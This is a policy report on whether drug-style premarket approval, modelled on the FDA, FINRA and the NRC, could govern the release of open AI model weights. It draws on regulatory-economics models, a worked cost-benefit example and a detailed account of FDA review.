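# Premarket approval regimes as models for reviewing AI model weights before release

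## What is premarket approval, and why consider it for model weights?

Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a public authority has examined the evidence on it and agreed. In the United States, this rule covers new medicines and the riskiest medical devices, and a similar rule requires a licence to build or run a nuclear power plant. Since about 2017, lawyers, computer scientists and legislators have proposed comparable rules for artificial intelligence. Much of the debate has been about products such as ChatGPT, which run on the developer's computers. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is a harder case because no one can undo the release.

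### What a release gives away

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Copying the files costs next to nothing, although producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

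Developers decide how much of this to share. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets the public use its image model through an application, and Anthropic and OpenAI do the same with their models but also let customers' software send requests to them. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training the finished model further for their own purposes, while OpenAI keeps the weights. A model that the public can reach only through its developer's servers is called a hosted model. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which means the public can download their weights. People often loosely call such models "open source", though the developers usually withhold the training data and code. This distinction matters little for review, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

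The developer of a hosted model keeps considerable control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The new owner can fine-tune the copy, remove the training that made it refuse harmful requests, and distribute the modified model, which the original developer may never learn about. A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while a developer that has published weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch.

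*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releasing a model's weights one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The framework is somewhat more credible on this point because one of the two organizations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a test for toxic output that the company required before release. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face (404 Media, *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*). The missed test covered toxicity, not weapons or hacking, so the consequences may have been minor. Still, Microsoft was too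 late to withdraw the model even though it acted within hours. Anthropic, by contrast, could disable two hosted models for every customer after it received a government order on 12 June 2026 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The term "irreversible" needs some qualification. Sharing sites can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a determined one will find another copy. The largest models also take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Both facts slow the spread of a released model, but they don't give the developer or a regulator any control back.

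The basic reason to consider review before release is that, if little can be done afterwards, protection has to come from the steps taken beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this conclusion directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, as one of its priorities. Such review matters in practice because open models are not far behind the best closed ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on biorisk questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that closed models generally lead by less than a year.

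Review can delay or block the release of open weights, which do a lot of good. Some research into how models work requires the weights themselves. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep its patient records there. Speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can fine-tune a model for themselves, and security teams can adapt one for defence. If a reviewer stops or delays a harmless model (a false refusal), people lose these benefits until the mistake is corrected, whereas the mistake of letting through a dangerous model (a false approval) lasts indefinitely. This difference favours caution for the most capable models, but it is a weak reason for caution with the rest, where in this report's judgment the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk.

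### Four kinds of review

Pre-clearance is any rule that requires someone to submit a product to a reviewer before using, selling or releasing it. Pre-release review is pre-clearance applied to an AI model. Two related arrangements often have similar names, but one starts too late to count as pre-clearance and the other gives the reviewer no say in whether the product goes ahead. A useful way to tell all four apart is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

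| Arrangement | If the reviewer does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval regime | The product stays off the market | A company applies to sell a new drug in the United States |
| Notice-and-wait regime | The product goes ahead after a fixed period | A company files its plan to test an experimental drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects |
| Filing after first use | The product is already in use | A brokerage firm sends in a mutual-fund advertisement shortly after first running it |
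| Disclosure with no power to stop | The product goes ahead, as it would have anyway | An AI developer reports test results to the government under Executive Order 14110 (2023) |

The lighter forms of review in the lower rows are reasonable for most products. A regulator that reads an advertisement a week late can still make the firm pull it, but released weights can't be recalled. If developers filed only after first use, the government would learn of a release too late to reverse it. Under a notice-and-wait rule, an irreversible release could go ahead whenever the regulator missed its deadline.

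In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

Without a veto, a review regime only requires developers to test their products and report the results. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but did not make release depend on them. A regime that has a veto but no testing only restricts entry, as when a city caps the number of taxi licences without checking how well the drivers drive. Carpenter and Ezell place the EU's AI Act closer to this second group because it requires high-risk systems to be assessed against set standards before deployment,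 which controls entry but is not approval in their sense.

A premarket regulator's powers over testing and market entry strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on how a firm runs its trials because it needs the results to decide whether to approve the product, and the firm complies because it can't sell the product without approval.

### Three regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US federal agency responsible for the safety of medicines, medical devices and the food supply. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has judged, largely from the company's own trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

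The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Its members are US brokerage firms. FINRA regulates how these firms advertise to the public, and its staff review some advertisements before use and others afterwards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses the construction and operation of civilian nuclear reactors, so a company needs its approval long before a plant produces any power.

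The FDA and the NRC are familiar models for AI review. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses both, along with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. FINRA is a less obvious choice, and its subject matter is much less dangerous, but it reviews material that firms publish rather than physical products such as drugs or reactors.

All three bodies can also act after granting approval. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and FINRA can discipline a firm over a misleading advertisement. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the FDA's approvals are reversible in practice because it can take a drug off the market. A reviewer of model weights could not reverse an approval once the weights were released.

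### From drugs to algorithms

Before ChatGPT, Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" argued that complex drugs resemble "black-box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot easily inspect, and that dangerous algorithms could cause the kind of crisis that had expanded the FDA's powers. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Tutt among the early advocates and recounts those crises. In 1938, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress first required proof that drugs were safe before they could be sold. It added a requirement for proof of efficacy in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad.

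The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three concrete reforms. Marcus began with "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He later explained that a developer should have to make a safety case to outside reviewers with scientific qualifications, showing why the benefits outweigh the harms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, along with specific tests before deployment and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed instead to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, saying that people can't just decide to build a nuclear power plant.

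Montgomery disagreed and saw no need for a new agency. IBM's position was that the law should regulate risky uses of AI. Senator Richard Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no control over what arrives from other countries, which remains a problem.

The witnesses' proposals fit open-weight models poorly. Marcus also asked for a monitoring agency with authority to recall products, which makes sense for ChatGPT but not for weights that people have already downloaded. Altman hoped to spare open-source developers and small researchers by licensing only models above some threshold, based on training compute or, as he preferred, on dangerous capability. An open-weight model near the frontier would still need a license.

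In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime with oversight audits for AI developers, summarized in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, proposed a more detailed scheme. It compared foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. The institute found the models at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It recommended requiring approval for the models themselves, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer. It also acknowledged that compliance costs could favour large companies, that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, and that a regulator without enough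 expertise might rely too heavily on the industry.

The AI Now Institute, which had convened its own group of experts, considered "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thought FDA-style review fits best at the level of the application, such as a program that reads X-rays, where a reviewer can ask whether the program works and whom it might hurt. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test against. This is a serious objection to reviewing weights, which are about as far from a particular use as an AI product gets. But reviewing applications would miss someone running a modified copy of a model in private, who would have no application to submit for review.

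AI Now also attributed the FDA's strength to the agency's control over market entry. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug they distrust. Model weights released as a free download get no such check. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, opposed licensing for a different reason, calling it a recipe for technological stagnation.

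Carpenter and Ezell examined the analogy more carefully in the same year. They listed the conditions that FDA-style approval depends on and found that frontier AI did not yet meet several of them. In July 2024, the introduction to AI Now's report described premarket enforcement of any kind as a distant prospect. Two years later, Executive Order 14409 defined a class of "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities.

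### Points of comparison

"An FDA for AI" does not specify most of what would determine whether such a body worked. Five features of existing premarket approval regimes matter most for reviewing model weights.

1. The standard of review, meaning what an applicant has to show and how convincingly. A drug company shows that a product helps patients with a named disease. Weights come with no named disease.
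2. The timetable, and especially the review clock: the deadline for a decision, with the rule for what follows if it passes. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so a review that took as long as that would outlast much of a model's useful life.
3. The reviewers' expertise, and where it comes from. The Ada Lovelace Institute worried about dependence on industry because knowledge of these models is concentrated there.
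4. Confidentiality. Every regulator holds trade secrets, but a reviewer of weights might hold the product itself. If the files leaked after a refusal, the leak would accomplish exactly what the refusal was meant to prevent.
5. The record of failures, both false approvals and false refusals, and how each regime found out about them and put them right. A regime that has relied on recalls to correct its false approvals would need to be a good deal more accurate at the gate if its product were weights.

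## How does a power to refuse reduce harm, and what does it cost?

A veto reduces harm because the regulator stops some of the bad products that reach it, and because firms that expect a hard review test more and drop weak products before they apply. But firms have to pay for the tests, everyone waits longer for new products, and some good products never reach the market because the regulator refused them or the firm gave up.

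When a company abandons a product before seeking approval, there is no refusal on record. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) uses development records for 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people. Companies eventually submitted 2,789 of them, or 16.7%, to the FDA. This figure shows how much of the sorting happens before FDA review, but it doesn't measure the effect of the FDA's veto, because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons and some of the remaining drugs had been neither submitted nor abandoned.

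### How a veto changes what firms do

A firm can profit from a product that is only slightly better than nothing. The regulator usually wants more than that, so the firm has to gather more evidence than it would need to convince itself. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the required tests, and little from the regulator's decision. They add that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to behave well toward a regulator whose approval it will soon need again. An AI company that plans a series of releases would have the same incentive, but a group that wants to publish one model and disband would not.

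A regulator has less leverage over a company after approving its product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Before release, a reviewer of open weights should therefore ask for every test it wants.

Carpenter and Ting mathematically modeled how firms decide whether to apply for approval. A firm has a product of uncertain quality and knows somewhat more about it than the regulator does. It can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails. At each stage, the firm can pay to apply, test again if it has a test left, or give up. Both the firm and the regulator want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

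Firms with the most promising products and results tend to apply early, while the others give up or keep testing in the hope of a better record. The worst products never reach the regulator, but products just below the standard do, because a lucky test result can make them look exactly like good ones. The regulator therefore approves some substandard products and refuses some good ones. A regulator that knew what the firm knows and could run its own tests would make neither mistake.

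If Carpenter and Ting's theory carries over to AI, a veto would work best against plainly dangerous models and worst against borderline ones, where the developer's private knowledge matters most. The theory also assumes that everyone sees every test. A developer that could run ten evaluations in private and submit the best three would have an advantage that no firm has in the theory.

One of Carpenter and Ting's less intuitive results is that false approvals rise when applying becomes more expensive. A firm that pays more to apply shows confidence in its product, so the regulator trusts it more and approves more often. They found only partial support for this in the FDA's record, but it is a reason to doubt that a large application fee would make a regime safer.

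### How strict should the regulator be?

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) treat testing as a running expense. A product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm pays for research, everyone sees the results, and the firm and the regulator revise the probability that the product is good. The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. They assume approval is irreversible, which fits model weights better than drugs.

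Two thresholds then determine the outcome. If the probability that the product is good rises to the upper threshold, the regulator approves it. If the probability falls to the lower one, the firm stops research and abandons the product. Raising the upper threshold gets the regulator more testing before each approval, but it also raises the lower threshold, because a firm that needs stronger evidence to win approval gives up sooner after bad results. A stricter regulator therefore approves fewer bad products but also loses more good ones, including some that firms abandon after unlucky early results.

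Henry and Ottaviani compare three degrees of regulatory power, which they match loosely to the history of American drug regulation:

- The firm chooses when to apply, and the regulator can only answer yes or no, once. Doctors judged drugs in roughly this way after 1905, when their professional association set up a council to screen them.
- The regulator can keep asking for more tests, as the FDA could after 1938.
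- The regulator can also fix its bar in advance and stick to it, as the FDA could after 1962.

Regulators and firms both do better when the regulator fixes the standard of evidence in advance instead of deciding case by case. A regulator that decides as it goes tends to ask for a little more evidence because the firm is paying, and firms that foresee this give up early. Committing to a somewhat lower standard encourages firms to do more research. A higher standard can be better, because it discourages wasteful testing, when the regulator also counts the cost of testing and firms stand to earn so much that they would keep testing unpromising products.

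If tests were free and delay harmless, a regulator with a fixed bar would make no errors. If testing is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better with the yes-or-no regulator, because firms persist for longer and good products arrive sooner. This favours a light veto for products that become outdated quickly, as AI models do. A light veto can still be demanding, because the yes-or-no regulator refuses any product whose expected effect on the public is negative. If a bad product could do enormous harm, the firm has to show that its product is very unlikely to be bad.

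### Two kinds of mistake

If the evidence stays the same, a regulator can approve fewer bad products only by refusing or delaying more good ones. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error.

How much risk of a wrong approval a regulator should accept depends on the stakes. Pancreatic cancer kills nearly all late-stage patients within five years, so they lose little by trying a drug that turns out not to work. For trials of drugs against it, a decision analysis quoted by the Foundation for Economic Education puts the best rate of false approvals at 27.9%, compared with the customary 2.5%. Wrongly approving the release of dangerous weights could cause great harm, much of it to people who never chose to take the risk.

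False approvals are usually easier to see than false refusals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* describes the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976, which unexpectedly caused 532 cases of paralysis, including 32 deaths. After such a mistake, reporters and members of Congress know whom to blame, and an official's career may not recover. When the FDA wrongly refuses a drug, patients who might have lived die of their disease, and their families seldom know that a treatment existed. The National Center for Policy Analysis' *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, which summarizes the views of Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, calls such errors "usually nonevents". Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore lean towards refusal.

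Both of these think tanks campaign for lighter regulation, but Carpenter and Ting found the same asymmetry when they tried to count the FDA's errors. They could estimate false approvals from later changes to drug labels and from withdrawals abroad. They did not try to count false refusals, because identifying the drugs that every country had wrongly rejected would require information that the regulators presumably lacked.

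A reviewer of model weights may not face the same pressure. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to write malware, investigators may never learn which model it was, so a false approval could also go unnoticed. If the reviewer refuses a finished model, its developer can publish the model's test scores and complain. The reviewer could therefore be biased towards approval, at least until someone traces a disaster to a particular release.

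### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of the models that developers want to release are dangerous. Each dangerous release does 1,000 units of harm, and every release, safe or dangerous, brings 30 units of benefit. Reviewers miss 30% of the dangerous models and refuse 10% of the safe ones, and the delay causes a loss of 2 units per model. These numbers are illustrative.

Without review, the average model brings benefits of 30 and harm of 20 (2% of 1,000), for a net benefit of 10. With review, 88.2% of models are safe and approved, and 0.6% are dangerous but still approved. Average benefits fall to 26.64 and average harm falls to 6. Subtracting 2 for the delay leaves a net benefit of 18.64, so review is better than no review on these numbers.

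Now suppose that the model is hosted, and that its developer can withdraw it in time to cut the harm from 1,000 to 200.

| Average per model | Open weights, no review | Open weights, review | Hosted model, no review | Hosted model, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 30 | 26.64 | 30 | 26.64 |
| Harm | −20 | −6 | −4 | −1.20 |
| Delay | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 18.64 | 26 | 23.44 |

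In both cases, review causes a loss of 5.36 units, of which 3.36 is lost benefits and 2 is delay. It prevents 14 units of harm for open weights but only 2.8 for the hosted model, so for the hosted model the loss is greater than the harm prevented. Review breaks even when a dangerous release would do about 383 units of harm.

With these numbers, Henry and Ottaviani's theory implies that a regulator that had to decide immediately should approve open weights only if it were at least 97% sure they were safe, compared with 85% for the hosted model.

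The result depends most on the size of the harm and the share of models that are dangerous. If fewer than about 0.7% of models were dangerous, reviewing open weights would cost more than it saved. The reviewers' accuracy matters less. With everything else unchanged, they could miss almost three-quarters of the dangerous models, or refuse almost 40% of the safe ones, and review would still save more than it cost. This makes designing a regime somewhat harder, because a regulator can measure and improve its reviewers' accuracy more easily than it can find out how many models are dangerous or how much harm they would do.

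The calculation also assumes that refusing a model keeps its abilities out of circulation. But another developer may publish equivalent weights, and if these do the same harm, the refusal has prevented nothing. Once the chance of that exceeds about 62%, review no longer has a net benefit, even for open weights. This threshold includes the substitutes' harm but not their benefits. If they also brought the usual benefits of 30, the threshold would rise to about 81%. A regime that can't reach other developers may therefore fail even if it accurately judges the models it reviews.

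The calculation so far assumes that developers submit the same models whether or not anyone reviews them, so it leaves out the second effect of a veto. If the prospect of review led developers to drop half of the dangerous models before applying, the value of review for open weights would rise from 18.64 to about 21.6. That gain would disappear if they also dropped about 12% of the safe models for the same reason.

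### When to decide in advance

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) prove a more general version of the contrast between open and hosted models in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. Their regulator can't test an activity beforehand. It can block the activity at the start, or allow it, learn its true effect, and then order the firm to undo it at some cost. Provided the firm would go ahead in any case, the regulator should block the activity only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator should allow even an activity it expects to be harmful, because it can learn the true effect and still order the activity undone.

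In the example, an unreviewed release of open weights is worth 10 on average, so a blanket ban would be a mistake. If 4% of models were dangerous, that average would fall to −10, and a regulator that couldn't test models should ban open releases but still allow hosted ones, which would be worth 22 on average. If the same reviewers as before checked the models, open releases would be worth 12.28 on average, and the ban would be unnecessary.

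Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that the threat of a later reversal can lead firms to make reversal harder. They suggest that Facebook did this by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a breakup costlier. Publishing weights would be an extreme version of this. If a government could order developers to withdraw hosted models but had no power over open releases, a developer that feared such an order could publish its model's weights so that the model could no longer be withdrawn.

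Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add liability, which makes the firm pay if its product turns out to be harmful. They recommend lenient approval for products that greatly benefit people other than the seller, such as vaccines in a pandemic, and would leave more of the learning until the product is in use. Open models can also greatly benefit others, but this advice relies on the regulator's power to withdraw a product that proves harmful, and the release of model weights is irreversible. A court can still make the developer pay after release, provided someone can trace the harm to its model and the developer has the money.

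### What has to be true for approval to work

The worked example holds only if a regulator can recognize a model, find its developer and estimate the danger. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make this possible for drugs and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

The FDA regulates an identifiable product, a particular molecule that the law helps to define. It can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. But a developer or user can change how dangerous an AI model is by fine-tuning it or building other software around it. Someone has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and whether test results for the old version still apply.

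Regulators generally know which companies are developing which drugs, because development is expensive and a company has to come forward to claim a patent. They also know who makes the leading AI models. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller organizations that are less able to handle heavy testing and reporting. The people who run an open-weight model are often not the ones who built it, and they may lack the expertise and staff to deal with a regulator.

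Drug regulators know where to look for most of what could go wrong. For example, researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver and can estimate how likely that damage is. There is no comparable body of knowledge about catastrophic harm from AI, and some of the possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of, so reviewers would have to work out what to test for as well as how to test for it.

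**Observable testing and development.** Companies must register a drug with the FDA before they study it in people, and hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians all see parts of the work. A new drug is also hard to hide because insurers and licensed doctors stand between the company and its customers. AI developers can test in private and have reasons to keep the results to themselves. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than testing one, because it takes so much computing power that the supplier may notice.

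To enforce an approval requirement, a regulator must be able to detect unapproved products and punish whoever releases them, which is hard when the developer is small, anonymous or abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that all this is easier in an industry with a small number of large firms. They think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't regard either as permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market for decades before it could veto new ones. Regulators might learn what they need to know about AI in the same way, through lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could come first and be hard to recover from.

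## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

A company that wants to sell a new drug designs, runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's scientists check the company's analysis before deciding whether to approve the drug. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went through this process in the 1990s. It is a useful example because Merck's trials met the standard and the FDA approved the drug on time, yet it turned out to cause heart attacks.

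### From the first volunteers to an application

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains those results and the plan for the first trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". This step is therefore a notice-and-wait regime within an approval regime. The FDA acknowledged in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the process gives reviewers "little time to decide". The short wait is tolerable because a first trial exposes few people and the FDA can stop it at any time.

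The trials then grow in three phases. Phase 1 trials typically give the drug to 20 to 80 people, usually healthy, to look for basic toxicity and learn how the body handles it. Phase 2 trials give it to as many as several hundred patients to find out whether it seems to work, and at what dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, whom the researchers normally assign at random. A company can ask the FDA to agree to the design of an important trial beforehand, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. Under Henry and Ottaviani's theory, the standard of evidence should be fixed in advance, and such an agreement is a practical way to do that.

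If the trial results look good, the company files a new drug application with the data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. Merck filed for Vioxx in November 1998, when about 5,000 people had taken the drug in its trials. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. Its statisticians then rerun the company's analyses, and its inspectors can visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials.

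The FDA ends its review with either an approval or a "complete response letter", which lists the problems that kept it from approving the application. The company can fix them and resubmit the application. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency approved 76% of the previous year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones at the first attempt. The agency approved Vioxx for arthritis and other pain in May 1999, six months after Merck applied.

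After approval, the company has to report side effects and ask permission for important changes to how it makes the drug. The FDA can require this because the company continues to make the drug. In fiscal 2024, the FDA received 1,411 requests for manufacturing changes that needed its prior approval, about 11 for every new application it accepted for review.

### What the evidence has to show

The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. This evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it, fairly and responsibly, that the drug works. A "well-controlled" trial has a sound comparison, so researchers can distinguish the drug's effect from chance, wishful thinking and the natural course of the disease.

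The FDA long took this to mean at least two convincing trials. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in any one trial. The chance that it passes two independent trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or 1 in 1,600. Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with other confirmatory evidence. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) examined the drugs approved from 2005 to 2012 and found that the FDA had relied on a single main trial for more than a third of the approved uses.

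FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks by judgement, not by formula. They set out how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, what benefit the trials showed, what the risks are, and whether anything can reduce them. A drug that damages the heart may be acceptable for a fatal cancer but not for headaches. The FDA makes this judgement for the uses on the label, but doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so the review doesn't cover everything people will do with it.

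### Accelerated approval and the Aduhelm case

In 1992, after protests by AIDS patients who were dying while they waited for drugs, the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. The company still needs substantial evidence, but it can show that the drug changes a surrogate, such as a laboratory measurement or tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company then has to run another trial to confirm that they do, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

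The most disputed use of this route was for Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two identical Phase 3 trials with a total of about 3,300 patients, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen then analysed more of the data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but that the high dose had not helped in the other trial.

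In November 2020, the FDA took the evidence to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose votes don't bind the agency. It asked whether the successful trial, in light of the rest of the data, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved Aduhelm the following June because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The FDA had not asked the committee to judge the drug on that basis, and three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

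The FDA argued that patients with a fatal disease and few options would accept some uncertainty. Its theory about amyloid later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that clears the protein, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. That result doesn't justify the Aduhelm decision, because the FDA changed the basis for approval after its advisers had rejected the original one. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, acted as the second check that the AI Now Institute describes. It restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in trials, and few people ever took the drug. Biogen gave it up in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

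Such open conflict is uncommon. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the FDA's decisions with the advice from 376 committee meetings held from 2008 to 2015. The agency departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers.

### The review clock

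In the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies for reviews and hire more staff with the money, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The FDA now commits to acting on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months of the 60-day filing date. The deadline is 6 months for priority applications, which are for drugs that would treat a serious condition significantly better than existing ones.

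| Step | Time limit | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a first trial in people | 30 days | The trial may start |
| Check that a new drug application is complete | 60 days | The review goes ahead |
| Priority review of a new drug | 6 more months | The drug stays off the market |
| Standard review of a new drug | 10 more months | The drug stays off the market |

"Act" means approve or refuse, so the FDA can meet a deadline by sending a refusal letter. If it misses the deadline, the company can complain but still can't sell the drug. The pressure to meet deadlines is political and financial, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

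The FDA usually meets its deadlines for deciding on new drugs. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority ones and 27 of 29 standard ones on time, and four more were still pending within their limits. The median approval in fiscal 2025 took an estimated 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones, counted from the day the application arrived. These times match the deadlines for a new drug, including the 60 days for filing, so the FDA evidently uses all the time it has.

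In June 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a much faster route. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* aims for a decision in one to two months on drugs that serve one of five national priorities, which include affordability and moving production to the United States. The legal standard for approval stays the same. The FDA's review team makes its own recommendation, then discusses it with a council of senior officials. The work can take longer than one to two months, since *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* also allows about 60 days for the company to send in material before it applies.

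*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA has awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual. But BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* describes how companies have struggled to learn how the agency chose the winners. Critics quoted in pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) object that the program has no basis in statute and suspect that the administration rewarded firms for price deals. In a talk reported in RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

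Makary left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. According to McGovern, career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The vouchers exposed a weakness in discretionary deadlines. Officials who can choose whose product gets a fast review have something valuable to trade, even if the approval standard stays the same.

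### Who reviews, and who pays

A review team includes doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists. The whole PDUFA programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, according to FDA's *FY 2025 PDUFA Financial Report*. That year the agency collected $1.458 billion in fees from drug companies, and the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. In the Office of New Drugs, which leads most reviews, fees paid for the equivalent of about 1,224 full-time staff in the programme, and ordinary government funding paid for 88.

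The fee doesn't depend on the decision, so the FDA gains nothing directly by approving a drug. But companies do influence the terms of the whole programme, because the industry and the agency negotiate its performance goals before each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The current terms expire in September 2027, and negotiating the proposed new ones took more than a year, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The AI Now Institute considers this arrangement a serious weakness because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it regulates. Public funding would avoid that problem, but before 1992 Congress didn't fund enough reviewers.

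Fees did not protect the agency from government cuts. In spring 2025, the health department announced it would eliminate about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but others retired early or left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that more than a year later, the agency had over 1,000 vacancies and no confirmed commissioner.

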